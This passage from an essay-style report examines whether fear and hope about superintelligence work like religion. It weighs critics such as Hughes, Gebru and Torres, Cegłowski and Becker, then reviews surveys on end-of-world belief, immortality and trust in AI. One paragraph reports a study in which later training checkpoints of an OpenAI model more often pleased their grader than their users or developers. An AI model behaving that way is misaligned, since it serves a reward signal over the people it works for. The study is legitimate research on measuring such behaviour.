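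Horváth and Lovász did no interviews and relied on published writings, including Bialecki's study of Mormon transhumanists. Their best example is a mother who had an urgent medical procedure because of complications in childbirth. She remembered growing fond of the machines that had given life to her and her son, and feeling filled with gratitude. Horváth and Lovász saw all of James's marks in experiences like hers, and concluded that transhumanism can function as a religion when it produces such experiences.

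This applies the test too loosely. The mother described her feelings very well, and many patients feel grateful to the equipment that saved them without having a mystical experience. She was already a Mormon transhumanist, so her religion may have shaped the memory. Horváth and Lovász rightly asked for more fieldwork, which could show whether atheists who expect superintelligence ever have such experiences.

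James judged religious experiences mainly by their effects on a person's life. If a vision of the Singularity made someone kinder and braver, he would count that in its favour, but the vision would give nobody else a reason to expect the Singularity.

### A critic inside the movement

Hughes helped lead the World Transhumanist Association, so he did not want to dismiss the movement. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he took three types of millennialism from Christian theology and applied them to politics and technology.

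- **Premillennialists** expect the world to get worse until a power beyond human control makes it perfect. Many Christians who await the Rapture think this way, and so did Marxists who expected capitalism to destroy itself.
- **Amillennialists** believe that the perfect world has already begun inside some institution. The early Catholic Church taught this about itself, and some foreign communists believed it about Stalin's Soviet Union.
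- **Post-millennialists** believe that people have to accomplish certain things first. This belief inspired Christian campaigns against slavery, and Lenin's followers held a secular version of it.

People who expect superintelligence could easily hold any of these three attitudes. A blogger who thinks the Singularity will come whatever anybody does is a premillennialist in this scheme. An engineer who believes humanity's future is already safe in her company's hands resembles an amillennialist. If she believes instead that her team must build superintelligence before a rival does, she is closer to a postmillennialist.

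Hughes then described four biases: too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalism, and messianism, the conviction that one person or group has a unique part in saving the world. These don't match the three types one to one, and people of any type can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. He linked fatalism directly to premillennialism, since people who believe they can't affect the outcome have little reason to try. Messianism goes best with the belief that human action decides everything. He named no special bias for amillennialists, though the obvious danger is that they will trust their chosen institution too much.

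He thought all four biases lead people to neglect politics. Someone who is sure that disaster is coming, or who trusts a single brilliant laboratory, sees no reason to want a new law. That is a serious problem for a religion meant to protect humanity, because its members would be most useful as voters and campaigners.

#### When fear is justified

Hughes did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary. He thought the fear people felt during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was entirely warranted, and that such fear could push slow institutions into action.

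His main example was the Millennium Bug. Old software stored years as two digits, so programmers warned that computers might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians took the problem as a sign of the end, and some secular people bought generators, guns and food. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Hughes thought fear had helped get the work done, though he accepted that people still disputed how much of it was necessary. The quiet outcome can't settle that dispute, because it could mean either that the repairs worked or that many of them weren't needed.

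Fear can also lead people to oppose useful research. In 2005 Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared technologies that copy themselves, condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome because they thought terrorists could use it to make a weapon. A year later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against that strain. Kurzweil and Joy may still have been right about the danger, since the same information can help both terrorists and vaccine researchers.

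### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres were much less sympathetic. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists use evidence to choose how to do the most good, and longtermists treat the distant future as a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres introduced the acronym in 2023 and published their full argument the next year. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, presents it as an answer to the question of why AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

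1. Companies are racing to build AGI, a machine that could do almost any intellectual task, without first showing that anyone should.
2. Engineers can test a machine built for a definite purpose, but they can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything.
3. Good engineering therefore doesn't explain the goal. It comes from a vision of perfected humans and a technological paradise, which has roots in twentieth-century eugenics.
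4. People who hold this vision use talk of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid answering for the harm their systems do now.

The second step is the strongest, and it has nothing to do with religion. A company testing a self-driving car can list the roads and weather it must handle, but nobody can write such a list for AGI. Testers can look for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, and still miss others. Yudkowsky could accept this step, since his reason for wanting a halt is that nobody knows how to make such a machine safe.

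The third step is weaker. Huxley and several other early transhumanists did support eugenics, but the history of an idea doesn't determine what people do with it later. The wish to build general machine intelligence also has other sources. In 1956, a year before Huxley published his essay on transhumanism, the scientists who founded AI research at Dartmouth College hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026) that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in AI's history.

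#### One faith with opposing sides

Torres calls TESCREAL a secular religion and has firsthand experience of several of its parts, having left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later left transhumanism too. In Torres's view, people who fear AI will end the world and people who want to build it faster belong to the same movement, because both hope humanity will one day re-engineer itself and fill the universe. Epstein, who has also studied the movement, compared the two sides to quarrelling denominations.

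In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, objected that the grouping joins people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of sick children it could have cured. Brennan accepted that the two men share assumptions that an outsider would notice, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections.

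Their opposition to each other doesn't show that they have no common religion. Catholics and Protestants fought wars while agreeing on most of their creed. But Brennan's objection does show how little the label predicts. Knowing that a believer is a "TESCREAList" tells a government almost nothing about whether he will support a ban on superintelligence. People on every side also accuse their opponents of being religious. Andreessen himself has accused people like Yudkowsky of preaching for an apocalypse cult.

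Globaia, which summarises the 2024 paper, notes that not everyone connected with the seven ideologies holds all of their views. Brennan complained that Torres often forgets this. Some effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become more than human.

Brennan also responded to people who think that resembling a religion discredits the fear of AI. If a community that works for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan wrote, then religion is a fine thing. Brennan argued that the real dispute with Torres was over facts, since how much people worry about AI depends on whether they believe it might kill everyone within 30 years. A belief can therefore have the structure of a religion and still be true. Later in the same essay, however, Brennan wrote that the dispute was entirely about what utopia should look like.

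Torres and Ozy Brennan could agree about every future event and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would push humans aside and eliminate them. Brennan thinks a computer copy with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan.

#### Did the ideas start the race?

If Torres is right, TESCREAL is the most influential science-based faith so far. Torres told Religion News Service that it had shaped all the major AI companies. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded its rival Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was too careless about safety.

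This history supports the claim that a small group of writers can change what powerful people do. It counts against the claim that such a change lowers the risk, because a man who spent years warning about superintelligence helped inspire one of the companies racing to build it. But it's hard to say how much the ideas mattered. AI companies also respond to investors, customers and competitors, and people with no interest in the far future might have started similar companies a few years later.

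### Cegłowski and the robed strangers

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a humorous case against the fear of superintelligence in a 2016 talk, published as *Superintelligence* on his site Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine robed strangers who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the inside view examines their arguments and may find no mistake, while someone who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that the strangers belong to a cult.

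Cegłowski thought that fear of AI looked bad from both views, and called it a form of religion. Its believers imagine a machine with the powers of God, or of the Devil if the programmers make a mistake. They insist that everyone must act now, and they need money. He also counted four ways in which superintelligence promises to defeat death:

1. Tiny medical machines keep the body young.
2. A computer runs a scan of the brain.
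3. The AI reconstructs dead people from records and from other people's memories of them.
4. If our world is already a simulation, whoever runs it restores a saved copy.

The outside view is useful for people who can't judge an argument themselves, but Cegłowski's opening story shows a case where it fails. He began with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, a concern he called legitimate. To an outsider, scientists discussing the end of the world in a remote desert compound would have looked rather like his robed strangers. The physicists settled the question by taking the inside view and doing the calculation.

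Cegłowski could reply that those physicists understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands minds. He compared today's knowledge of the mind to alchemy. But as he mentioned, alchemists worked with mercury, which is poisonous whether or not anyone understands it. This ignorance is as good a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety as confident predictions of doom.

He also claimed that anyone who fears AI has to accept a set of other beliefs, including that people will upload their minds and conquer the galaxy. Brennan's effective altruists show that this is false, since a person can think a machine might kill everyone without believing that one will resurrect the dead.

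Another complaint was that believers multiply enormous numbers of future people by tiny probabilities. Some philosophers do argue this way, but Brennan replied that most people who worry about AI expect it soon and don't think the danger is tiny. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million

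That is a reason to act even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. The 5% figure may be far too high, but that is a dispute about evidence.

#### Cats, emus and experiments

Cegłowski doubted that intelligence brings as much power as believers suppose. He said the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus, but the birds scattered and got away. These are good reminders that a clever plan can fail. But humans have wiped out many other species, including the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island, and none of those species could have wiped us out.

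In his most quoted line, Cegłowski compares AI risk to string theory, an area of physics that is famously hard to test. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated his remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". In the original talk, the sentence continues "given our current technology", which has since changed. In July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of its training and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Researchers can now test part of what Cegłowski called inaccessible to experiment, though this result doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

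Other parts of his talk have held up better. He warned that people who think they are saving the universe may feel entitled to run it, and that they may neglect the harm their own industry is doing. Both warnings could be right even if superintelligence is dangerous.

### Becker on power and distraction

The science journalist Adam Becker developed that warning into a book, *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to the publisher's description, Silicon Valley's plans to escape death and grow without limit are about the power of a few rich men and do little to prepare anyone for the future. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* reports that Becker finds this vision both implausible and morally troubling.

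Becker's suspicion of motives is reasonable. A billionaire who promises immortality in a century wants trust and money now, and the people who pay can't get their money back if he is wrong. But a belief can be true even if the people promoting it profit from it. Drug companies profit from saying that vaccines work, and doctors have good evidence that they do.

The argument also fits some believers better than others. Andreessen invests in technology and would benefit if governments left AI companies alone, while Yudkowsky's proposed halt would cost those companies a fortune. Becker has an answer to this, since he opens his book with Yudkowsky's own hopes for perfect health and immortality, as Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Yudkowsky may want to stop AI development today and still hope for the future that safe AI could bring, but that hope doesn't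 turn his proposal to close the laboratories into a plan to enrich their owners.

Becker's complaint about distraction is easier to check. He said in Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths* that people are solving imaginary future problems "while the world burns right in front of us". Brennan had already answered similar charges by saying that large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive now and people in the future. These funders pay for malaria nets as well as AI research. The complaint would be stronger if Becker could show that money for AI safety would otherwise have gone to the poor rather than to another technology company.

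### Telling faith from forecast

No research can settle what the word religion should mean, but it's possible to find out whether people treat a belief as a forecast. Three questions help:

1. Does the prediction have a date, so that everyone can see if it fails?
2. What do believers do when it fails?
3. Do people who don't share the believers' hopes come to the same conclusion?

Setting a date doesn't distinguish a forecast from a religious belief, since religious people set dates too. William Miller, an American farmer who studied the Bible closely, led many thousands of people to expect Christ's return by October 1844. When nothing happened, some of them, whose group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, decided that Christ had instead begun a new task in heaven on the predicted day, which nobody on Earth could check. A forecaster would have concluded that something was wrong with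 Miller's method.

Predictions about superintelligence have a mixed record. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. By 2023, AI could write essays and computer code, but it was not superhuman in general. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 and Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity have not yet passed. The technology writer Kevin Kelly said that such dates tend to fall within the predictor's expected lifetime, and suspected wishful thinking. In 2012, the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this on 95 predictions and found little support for it. They did find that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made, which is a reason to distrust such dates.

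Measurements of progress allow a much quicker test. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task AI can complete half the time, judged by how long skilled people need for it. The answer was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set. If the pace continues, a year brings

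12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold increase

By November 2027, task length would grow from 27 hours to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and anyone will be able to check whether it does.

This is good evidence for people who expected fast progress, but it doesn't show that AI will lead to extinction or paradise. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and an AI that can do seven weeks of programming may or may not obey the people who run it. No amount of programming skill would show that a machine could bring back the dead, either.

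Outsiders are less worried about extinction from AI than specialists are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to debate for months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert said 3%, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. But the superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. They gave it a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk counts against near-certainty of doom, but they may have underestimated AI's dangers as well as its progress.

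The answers therefore differ from one claim to the next, even when the same person believes them all.

| Claim | Does it have a date? | What would count against it? | Do outsiders agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon do much longer tasks | Yes | A stall in the measurements | Many do |
| The Singularity will come by 2045 | Yes | A long stall before then | They are divided |
| Superintelligence would kill everyone | Usually not | Years of far stronger AI that stays under control | Most think it unlikely, but few rule it out |
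| Superintelligence will raise the dead | No | Nothing that believers have named | Few do |

The claim about extinction is hard to test because nobody would be left to confirm it. People who make it can still predict how weaker machines will behave, and change their minds if those predictions fail. The claim about resurrection offers no such intermediate tests. Kurzweil has published dated forecasts of computing power, which can be publicly disproved. But he has also speculated in an interview about using technology to bring back his dead father, and if that never happened in his lifetime, he still wouldn't know he was wrong.

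## Surveys and experiments on end-of-world belief and risk

Founders of science-based religions hope their teaching will change how people respond to dangerous technology. But someone who believes the world is about to end, or to become a paradise, might work harder to protect it or might stop worrying about it. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of how such beliefs relate to risk.

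The psychologists first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a questionnaire. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, after publicly registering their hypothesis and analysis plan. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, lists the five facets of belief that the questionnaire measures:

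1. how soon the end will come
2. whether humans will cause it
3. whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
4. how much influence the person has over it
5. whether it will ultimately be good or bad

The "end" in these questions can mean something other than extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some people mean the collapse of civilisation, and others mean a transformation that leads to utopia.

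The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological kind covered AI and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Felton (2026) quotes these actions from the paper in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*.

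Felton also reports that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Fewer people agree with narrower claims. According to the Pew Research Center, 8% of white, 14% of Hispanic and 19% of black Americans think that Jesus will probably return in their lifetime, and many more are unsure. Evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to expect that God would bring about the end and that it would be good. People without a religion rarely expected either, but they agreed with everyone else that humans will help decide what happens.

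### What went with fear and with action

People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the risk they were assigned as more severe and supported extreme action more. People who thought God would cause the end supported such action less. Those who felt some personal control over the end tolerated more risk and supported more action.

In *Apocalypse now?*, from the UC Irvine School of Social Ecology, Billet argues that people who expect the world to end soon care deeply about the future, and that the content of their beliefs shapes what they want to do. Some earlier researchers had suggested that such people care less about the future.

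According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These effects are fairly large for a survey of attitudes. A single measure that explained 15% of the variation would have a correlation of about 0.39 with perceived risk (√0.15 ≈ 0.39). StudyFinds compares the 15% with a figure of under 6% for political conservatism, but the comparison is misleading because the second figure is the share of variation in beliefs about the end, not perceived risk, that conservatism explains.

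People who expected the end of the world to be good tolerated more risk, as one might guess, but they were also more supportive of extreme action. The second result puzzled the researchers, and religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain it.

The choice of actions may be part of the answer. People who expect a better order to replace the present one might support martial law or a revolution because they see it as the start of that change. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of attitudes to climate change, cites research on young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance of renewal rather than simply as destruction. If this explanation is right, support for "extreme action" partly reflects a wish for upheaval, which a founder should not mistake for a wish to prevent disaster.

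### Which comes first, the belief or the fear

The researchers randomly assigned the risk each person read about, but they could not assign beliefs about the end of the world, so the attitudes could have produced the beliefs rather than the reverse. For example, someone who already thinks nuclear weapons are a severe danger may conclude that the end is near. The questions also overlap, since believing that humans will destroy the world is close to believing that man-made dangers are serious. The patterns held after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism and conservatism, which rules out those two explanations but not reverse causation or the overlap between questions.

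The survey also provides little evidence about views on AI, because only about 280 people read about technological risks and that category combined AI with disinformation. A person who wants strong action against disinformation may have no opinion about superintelligence.

The results of an older survey are less encouraging about the effects of fear. For *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. About a quarter thought humans had at least a 50% chance of being wiped out within 100 years. The table shows how many people in this group, and how many of the other participants, agreed with each of six statements, which are shortened here.

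| Statement | Chance of extinction under 50% | Chance of extinction 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 44% | 60% |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 32% | 38% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 29% | 58% |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 31% | 47% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 78% | 77% |
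| Hope rests with a growing global movement for a better world | 69% | 65% |

Randle and Eckersley found that people who expected extinction were twice as likely to believe in a final battle between good and evil, and more likely to want to look after those close to them. They were no more likely to believe in changing the world. People who expected extinction also worried more about their personal lives, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to worry.

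The two surveys covered different questions, so their results can both be true. Nearly everyone can agree that the world needs a new outlook, so frightened people can't agree much more than others do. Far fewer people would accept martial law, which leaves more room for fear to increase support. But these figures provide no evidence that fear of extinction will lead people to join a hopeful movement.

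### Where a cosmist would stand

Billet and colleagues' five facets suggest how a convert to modern cosmism might respond to AI. The table sets out the steps. They are an inference from the survey's general results, since it did not study cosmists, who are rare even among transhumanists.

| Facet | A cosmist's likely view | What the survey would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The world will be transformed within decades | More perceived risk, more support for action |
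| Human cause | People will build the machines that do it | More perceived risk, more support for action |
| Divine cause | No god is in charge | No loss of support for action |
| Personal control | Humanity can steer, and each person can help | More tolerance of risk, more support for action |
| Good or bad | Joy, growth and freedom | More tolerance of risk, more support for action |

These results suggest that the convert would see the danger clearly but tolerate it and favour drastic measures, which is close to the mood of Goertzel's *Manifesto*. A follower of Yudkowsky who expects AI to kill everyone would give similar answers on the first three facets and the opposite answer on the last, so the results suggest he would see as much danger as the convert but tolerate less of it.

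The prediction has two weaknesses. In the survey, the people who expected a good ending were mostly religious and also expected God to bring it about. Cosmists expect humans to do so, and the effects of the two beliefs may not add up in such an unusual combination. Some cosmists also would not fit the table. Prisco's "cosmic operating system" sounds much like divine control, which would lower the predicted support for action.

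If the prediction holds, though, it is a problem for the proposals. Their founders want to attract people with the promise of a wonderful future, and in the survey, people who believed in such a future tended to accept more danger.

### Immortal souls and the end of humanity

Most of the new religions also promise some way to escape death. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) ran five studies on whether people who believe in an immortal soul are more willing to accept that humanity will end. Levesque (2016) describes the designs in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*.

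The participants answered questions about their religion in a screening survey. Weeks later they took part in what they thought was a study of personality and of how people evaluate scientific articles. One of the articles predicted the end of humanity.

1. In the first study, people who firmly believed in a soul resisted the article less than people who did not.
2. The second study, with 81 people, added an unrelated scientific article. Both groups accepted that one about equally, so believers in the soul were not simply readier to agree with science.
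3. In the third study, with 80 people, some participants first answered questions about symbolic immortality, which means living on through fame, works of art or an effect on one's community. Firm believers who had done this agreed less with the prediction of the end.
4. The fourth study, with 144 people, compared those questions with questions about the participant's own death or about severe dental pain. Only the questions about symbolic immortality made firm believers agree less.
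5. The fifth study, with 74 people, moved the end to between 50 and 200 years in the future, so that participants would not be thinking about the deaths of their families. The pattern stayed the same.

Lifshin and colleagues explain this as protection against the fear of death. People who believe the soul survives whatever happens on Earth can look calmly at evidence that humanity will end. Extinction threatens those who rely instead on fame or good works, which last only as long as there are people to remember them.

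This fits Torres's (2017) argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people who expect an afterlife will worry less about catastrophes. But Torres also argued that Christianity and Islam rule out human extinction, and cited a 2009 survey in which Christians overwhelmingly denied that it would happen, so it is odd that believers in the soul were the ones who accepted the article. They may have read it as describing the end of life on Earth, which their religion allows, rather than the end of everyone.

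The studies also measured only whether participants agreed with an article, and did not ask them to do anything about the threat. Agreement could be useful, since people who deny a danger will not act on it, or it could be resignation.

The samples were also small. The fourth study divided 144 people among three sets of questions, or 48 for each. If half of these were firm believers, each average for believers came from about 24 people. Other experiments in this tradition have not replicated well. A classic study by Jeff Greenberg, who also worked on the soul research, found that thinking about death made people defend their country more strongly. When a group of laboratories repeated it in 2022, they found almost no effect.

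### Would a mindfile work like a soul?

Terasem's mindfiles and Bainbridge's recorded personalities are meant to let people literally survive death, as a soul would, but they are useless if nobody is left alive to open them.

By Lifshin and colleagues' reasoning, technological immortality should therefore act more like the hope of being remembered than like belief in a soul. Extinction would both kill a Terasem member and end her chance of coming back. That gives her a strong reason to prevent it, but also a reason not to believe evidence that it is coming, just as believers agreed less with the article after thinking about their legacy.

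The survey Terasem paid for fits this, since very few of its respondents predicted extinction. But people who like technology are probably already optimistic about it, so the respondents' hopes of living forever may have nothing to do with their predictions.

Some doctrines would protect people from distress as belief in a soul does. For example, a follower of Tsiolkovsky who believed that atoms are immortal and happy could read the worst news about AI calmly.

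Experimenters can at least change such hopes briefly. In 2003 the psychologist Mark Dechesne and his colleagues gave some people an article presenting near-death experiences as evidence of an afterlife, and others an article explaining them as products of a dying brain. When the researchers reminded both groups of death, those who had read the hopeful article reacted less defensively. Because this hope came from an article in scientific language rather than from a church, it is a closer model for a science-based religion than belief in the soul is.

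In 2018, Lifshin, Greenberg and others reported a two-way relationship between belief in an afterlife and support for extending life indefinitely. One would expect this if people treat medicine and heaven as alternative answers to the fear of death. The finding doesn't show how people who put their hope in life extension will react to a danger that could kill everyone before it is available.

### Thinking about God and trusting machines

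Religion might also affect how much people trust AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who were thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, and relied less on human ones, for choices ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental treatment. The researchers proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. They also found a matching pattern in data on the use of automated financial advisers, drawn from 53,563 people in 21 countries.

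This effect, which would be worrying for a religion meant to protect people from AI, did not replicate. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five experiments originally run online and found an effect not statistically different from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives correlations of 0.00 to 0.03 for four of them, the largest of which accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation between people.

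In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) answered that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on their existing attitudes to AI. Those attitudes may well have changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But an effect that disappears when people get used to chatbots is of little use for predicting how a religion would influence its members for decades. Moore and his colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so some form of the effect may still exist.

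Experiments of this kind have a poor record. Researchers once reported that reminders of God make people take more risks. That finding would be even more relevant here, but two large replications with 1,104 people found no such effect. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* compared people in Japan who wrote about God with people who wrote about their daily activities, and found that writing about God made people feel smaller. This supports the first step of Karataş and Cutright's explanation, but feeling smaller does not by itself show that people would obey a computer.

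#### People who pray and people who ask

Lasting religious habits show a clearer link with AI than brief reminders of religion do. In two preregistered studies in 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026) asked 695 Americans how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot. Religious practice and seeking moral advice from a chatbot were correlated at 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

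Most of the link between religious behaviour and seeking advice from chatbots seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. The researchers also asked how often people consulted 13 other non-religious, non-AI sources. In the first study, each extra point on the seven-point scale of religious behaviour was associated with 0.32 of a point more advice from chatbots. When the analysis accounted for use of the other 13 sources, the figure fell to 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. Seeing chatbots as a moral authority explained a smaller part of the link.

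These are again correlations, and the direction of influence is uncertain. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, tested the opposite direction by randomly assigning 1,400 people to read about advances in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI weakened their religious conviction, at least temporarily. A church that constantly talks about AI might therefore weaken its members' faith, which it hopes to draw on.

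If the habit of seeking advice does carry over, it is a particular problem for a religion like Way of the Future. Its members would be people who look for moral guidance and who worship a machine that could give it to them. If they asked the machine whether it was safe, they would find it hard to judge the answer.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people a science-based religious message and then measured their views on AI. The nearest comparison is a secular study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), of 89 people who attended a public lecture event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% beforehand to 56.9% afterward, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. They were already very worried, and all of them attended the same event, so some of the change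 could come from wanting to give the answer the speakers seemed to expect. The result suggests that a religious message would have to change views more than an ordinary lecture does to be worth the effort.

A proper test would assign people at random to one of four groups:

1. The first group reads nothing about AI.
2. The second reads a plain account of the dangers and what people can do about them.
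3. The third reads the same facts, but the text presents protecting humanity as a sacred duty that joins the living to the dead and the unborn.
4. The fourth reads the third group's text with an added promise that future science will resurrect everyone if humanity survives.

Comparing the second group with the third would show the effect of the religious language, and comparing the third with the fourth would show the effect of the promise of resurrection. If Lifshin and colleagues are right about symbolic immortality, the fourth group might be the least willing to believe that extinction is likely.

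Such differences would probably be small, so the groups would have to be large. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

16 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, each group needs 16 ÷ 0.04 = 400 people, or 1,600 in all. Detecting a difference half that size would take 6,400.

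The researchers would need to ask whether people want AI development to speed up or slow down, as well as how strongly they feel. Prisco and Yudkowsky are both highly motivated, but Prisco wants to speed AI up and Yudkowsky wants to stop it. Participants could choose between a halt, a slowdown and faster development, then decide whether to give part of their payment to a group working for the policy they chose. Asking them again six months later would show whether any effects lasted. It would also help to measure beforehand how much participants dislike the idea of "playing God", since a message about building resurrection machines could repel the people most used to religious language. *God or the Machine?* examined this dislike as a possible reason religious Americans see AI as a threat.

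Researchers could learn little about a real religion even from a good result, because reading a text for ten minutes is very different from belonging to a congregation. To study belonging, they could randomly assign people to be invited to either a weekly science-based service or a weekly discussion group on the same dangers. They would need to follow everyone they invited for a year and include those who stopped coming or never came in the results. If most people invited to the service never attended, the researchers would learn something about whether such a religion can grow, regardless of how it affected the few who came.

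## Established religions and public opinion on dangerous technology

Twice in the past half-century, pollsters have surveyed the public before and after Catholic leaders issued an authoritative teaching on a dangerous technology. The American bishops condemned the nuclear arms race in 1983, and Pope Francis called for a rapid move away from fossil fuels in 2015. These cases are the best available guide to how far religious leaders could change public opinion about AI.

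### The American bishops and nuclear weapons

In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them, and Ronald Reagan's government was building more. In May 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States approved a pastoral letter, a formal document of teaching, by 238 votes to 9 (Fahey, *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution*, 2022). They rejected any first use of nuclear weapons, accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament, and supported a freeze in which both sides would stop adding to their arsenals. The letter (USCCB, *The Challenge of Peace*, 1983) asked Catholics to give the bishops' moral judgements "serious consideration" but did not order them to agree. The bishops also hoped to contribute to the wider public debate.

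Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, looked for an effect of the letter in the General Social Survey, which questions a new sample of Americans each time. Between 1983 and 1984, the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose by about 20 percentage points. Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, reanalyzed the data and agreed that Catholics had reacted sharply, but found that the reaction did not last. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5 points more likely than Protestants to think military spending was too high, about the same gap as before the letter.

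The comparison with Protestants matters because opinion was changing across the whole country. According to NORC's *Americans View The Military*, support for higher military spending fell from 31% to 19% of the public between 1982 and 1984. Catholic opinion could therefore have changed without any influence from the bishops.

The measurement was also shaky. The survey's organisers tried out three versions of the question in 1984, so only a third of about 1,470 participants heard the original wording. Roughly a quarter of Americans were Catholic, which leaves about 120 Catholics. The margin of error for a group that small is

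1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points either way

A 20-point rise is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but the true rise could be quite different. Two other researchers, Henry Kenski and William Lockwood, found a gap between Catholics and Protestants only among people who heard the original wording, which mentioned "armaments". None of the versions of the question asked specifically about nuclear weapons.

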